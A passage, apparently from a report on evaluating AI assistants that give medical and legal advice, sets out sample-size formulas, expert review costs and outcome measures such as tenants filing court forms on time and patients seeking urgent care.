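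Experts should also compare the new model's answers with the current model's, without knowing which is which and without a rubric. If the new model's true win rate differs from 50% by *d*, the number of comparisons needed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

*n* = 1.96 / *d*²

Comparisons won't reveal a rare but dangerous error, so experts should also check a random sample of answers for harm. If they find no serious faults in 300 answers, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1%.

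| Check | Expert time | Cost at $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 196 comparisons, to detect a 60% win rate | 6.3 hours | $784 |
| 784 comparisons, to detect a 55% win rate | 25.1 hours | $3,136 |
| 300 answers read for serious faults, at 4.73 minutes each | 23.7 hours | $2,956 |
| New rubrics for 200 questions, at an hour each | 200 hours | $25,000 |

Blind comparisons cost little compared with the training data, so leaving them out saves almost nothing. The new rubrics cost more, but the developer can reuse them for several releases, as long as nobody adjusts the model to score well on them.

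None of these checks measures what users do with the advice. A developer can release the new model to a random share of consenting users and ask them a week or two later whether they saw a doctor, changed a medicine or filed the court form. For a tenant, filing on time is a better measure of the advice than winning the case, because filing on time depends largely on the advice and the landlord's evidence may decide the case.

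Proving an effect on health is much harder. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. If treatment fails for 2% of patients and better advice would reduce that to 1.8%, a trial needs about 146,000 patients in total, and more if it randomizes clinicians instead of patients. Epocrates, a medical reference service, likewise reports that detecting modest gains in a setting like the Kenyan clinics would take more than 100,000 patients, and that future trials may have to measure steps in care instead. For most assistants, the practical choice is therefore to track an action that the advice is meant to cause, such as a visit to urgent care the same night, and to have experts check whether it was the right one.
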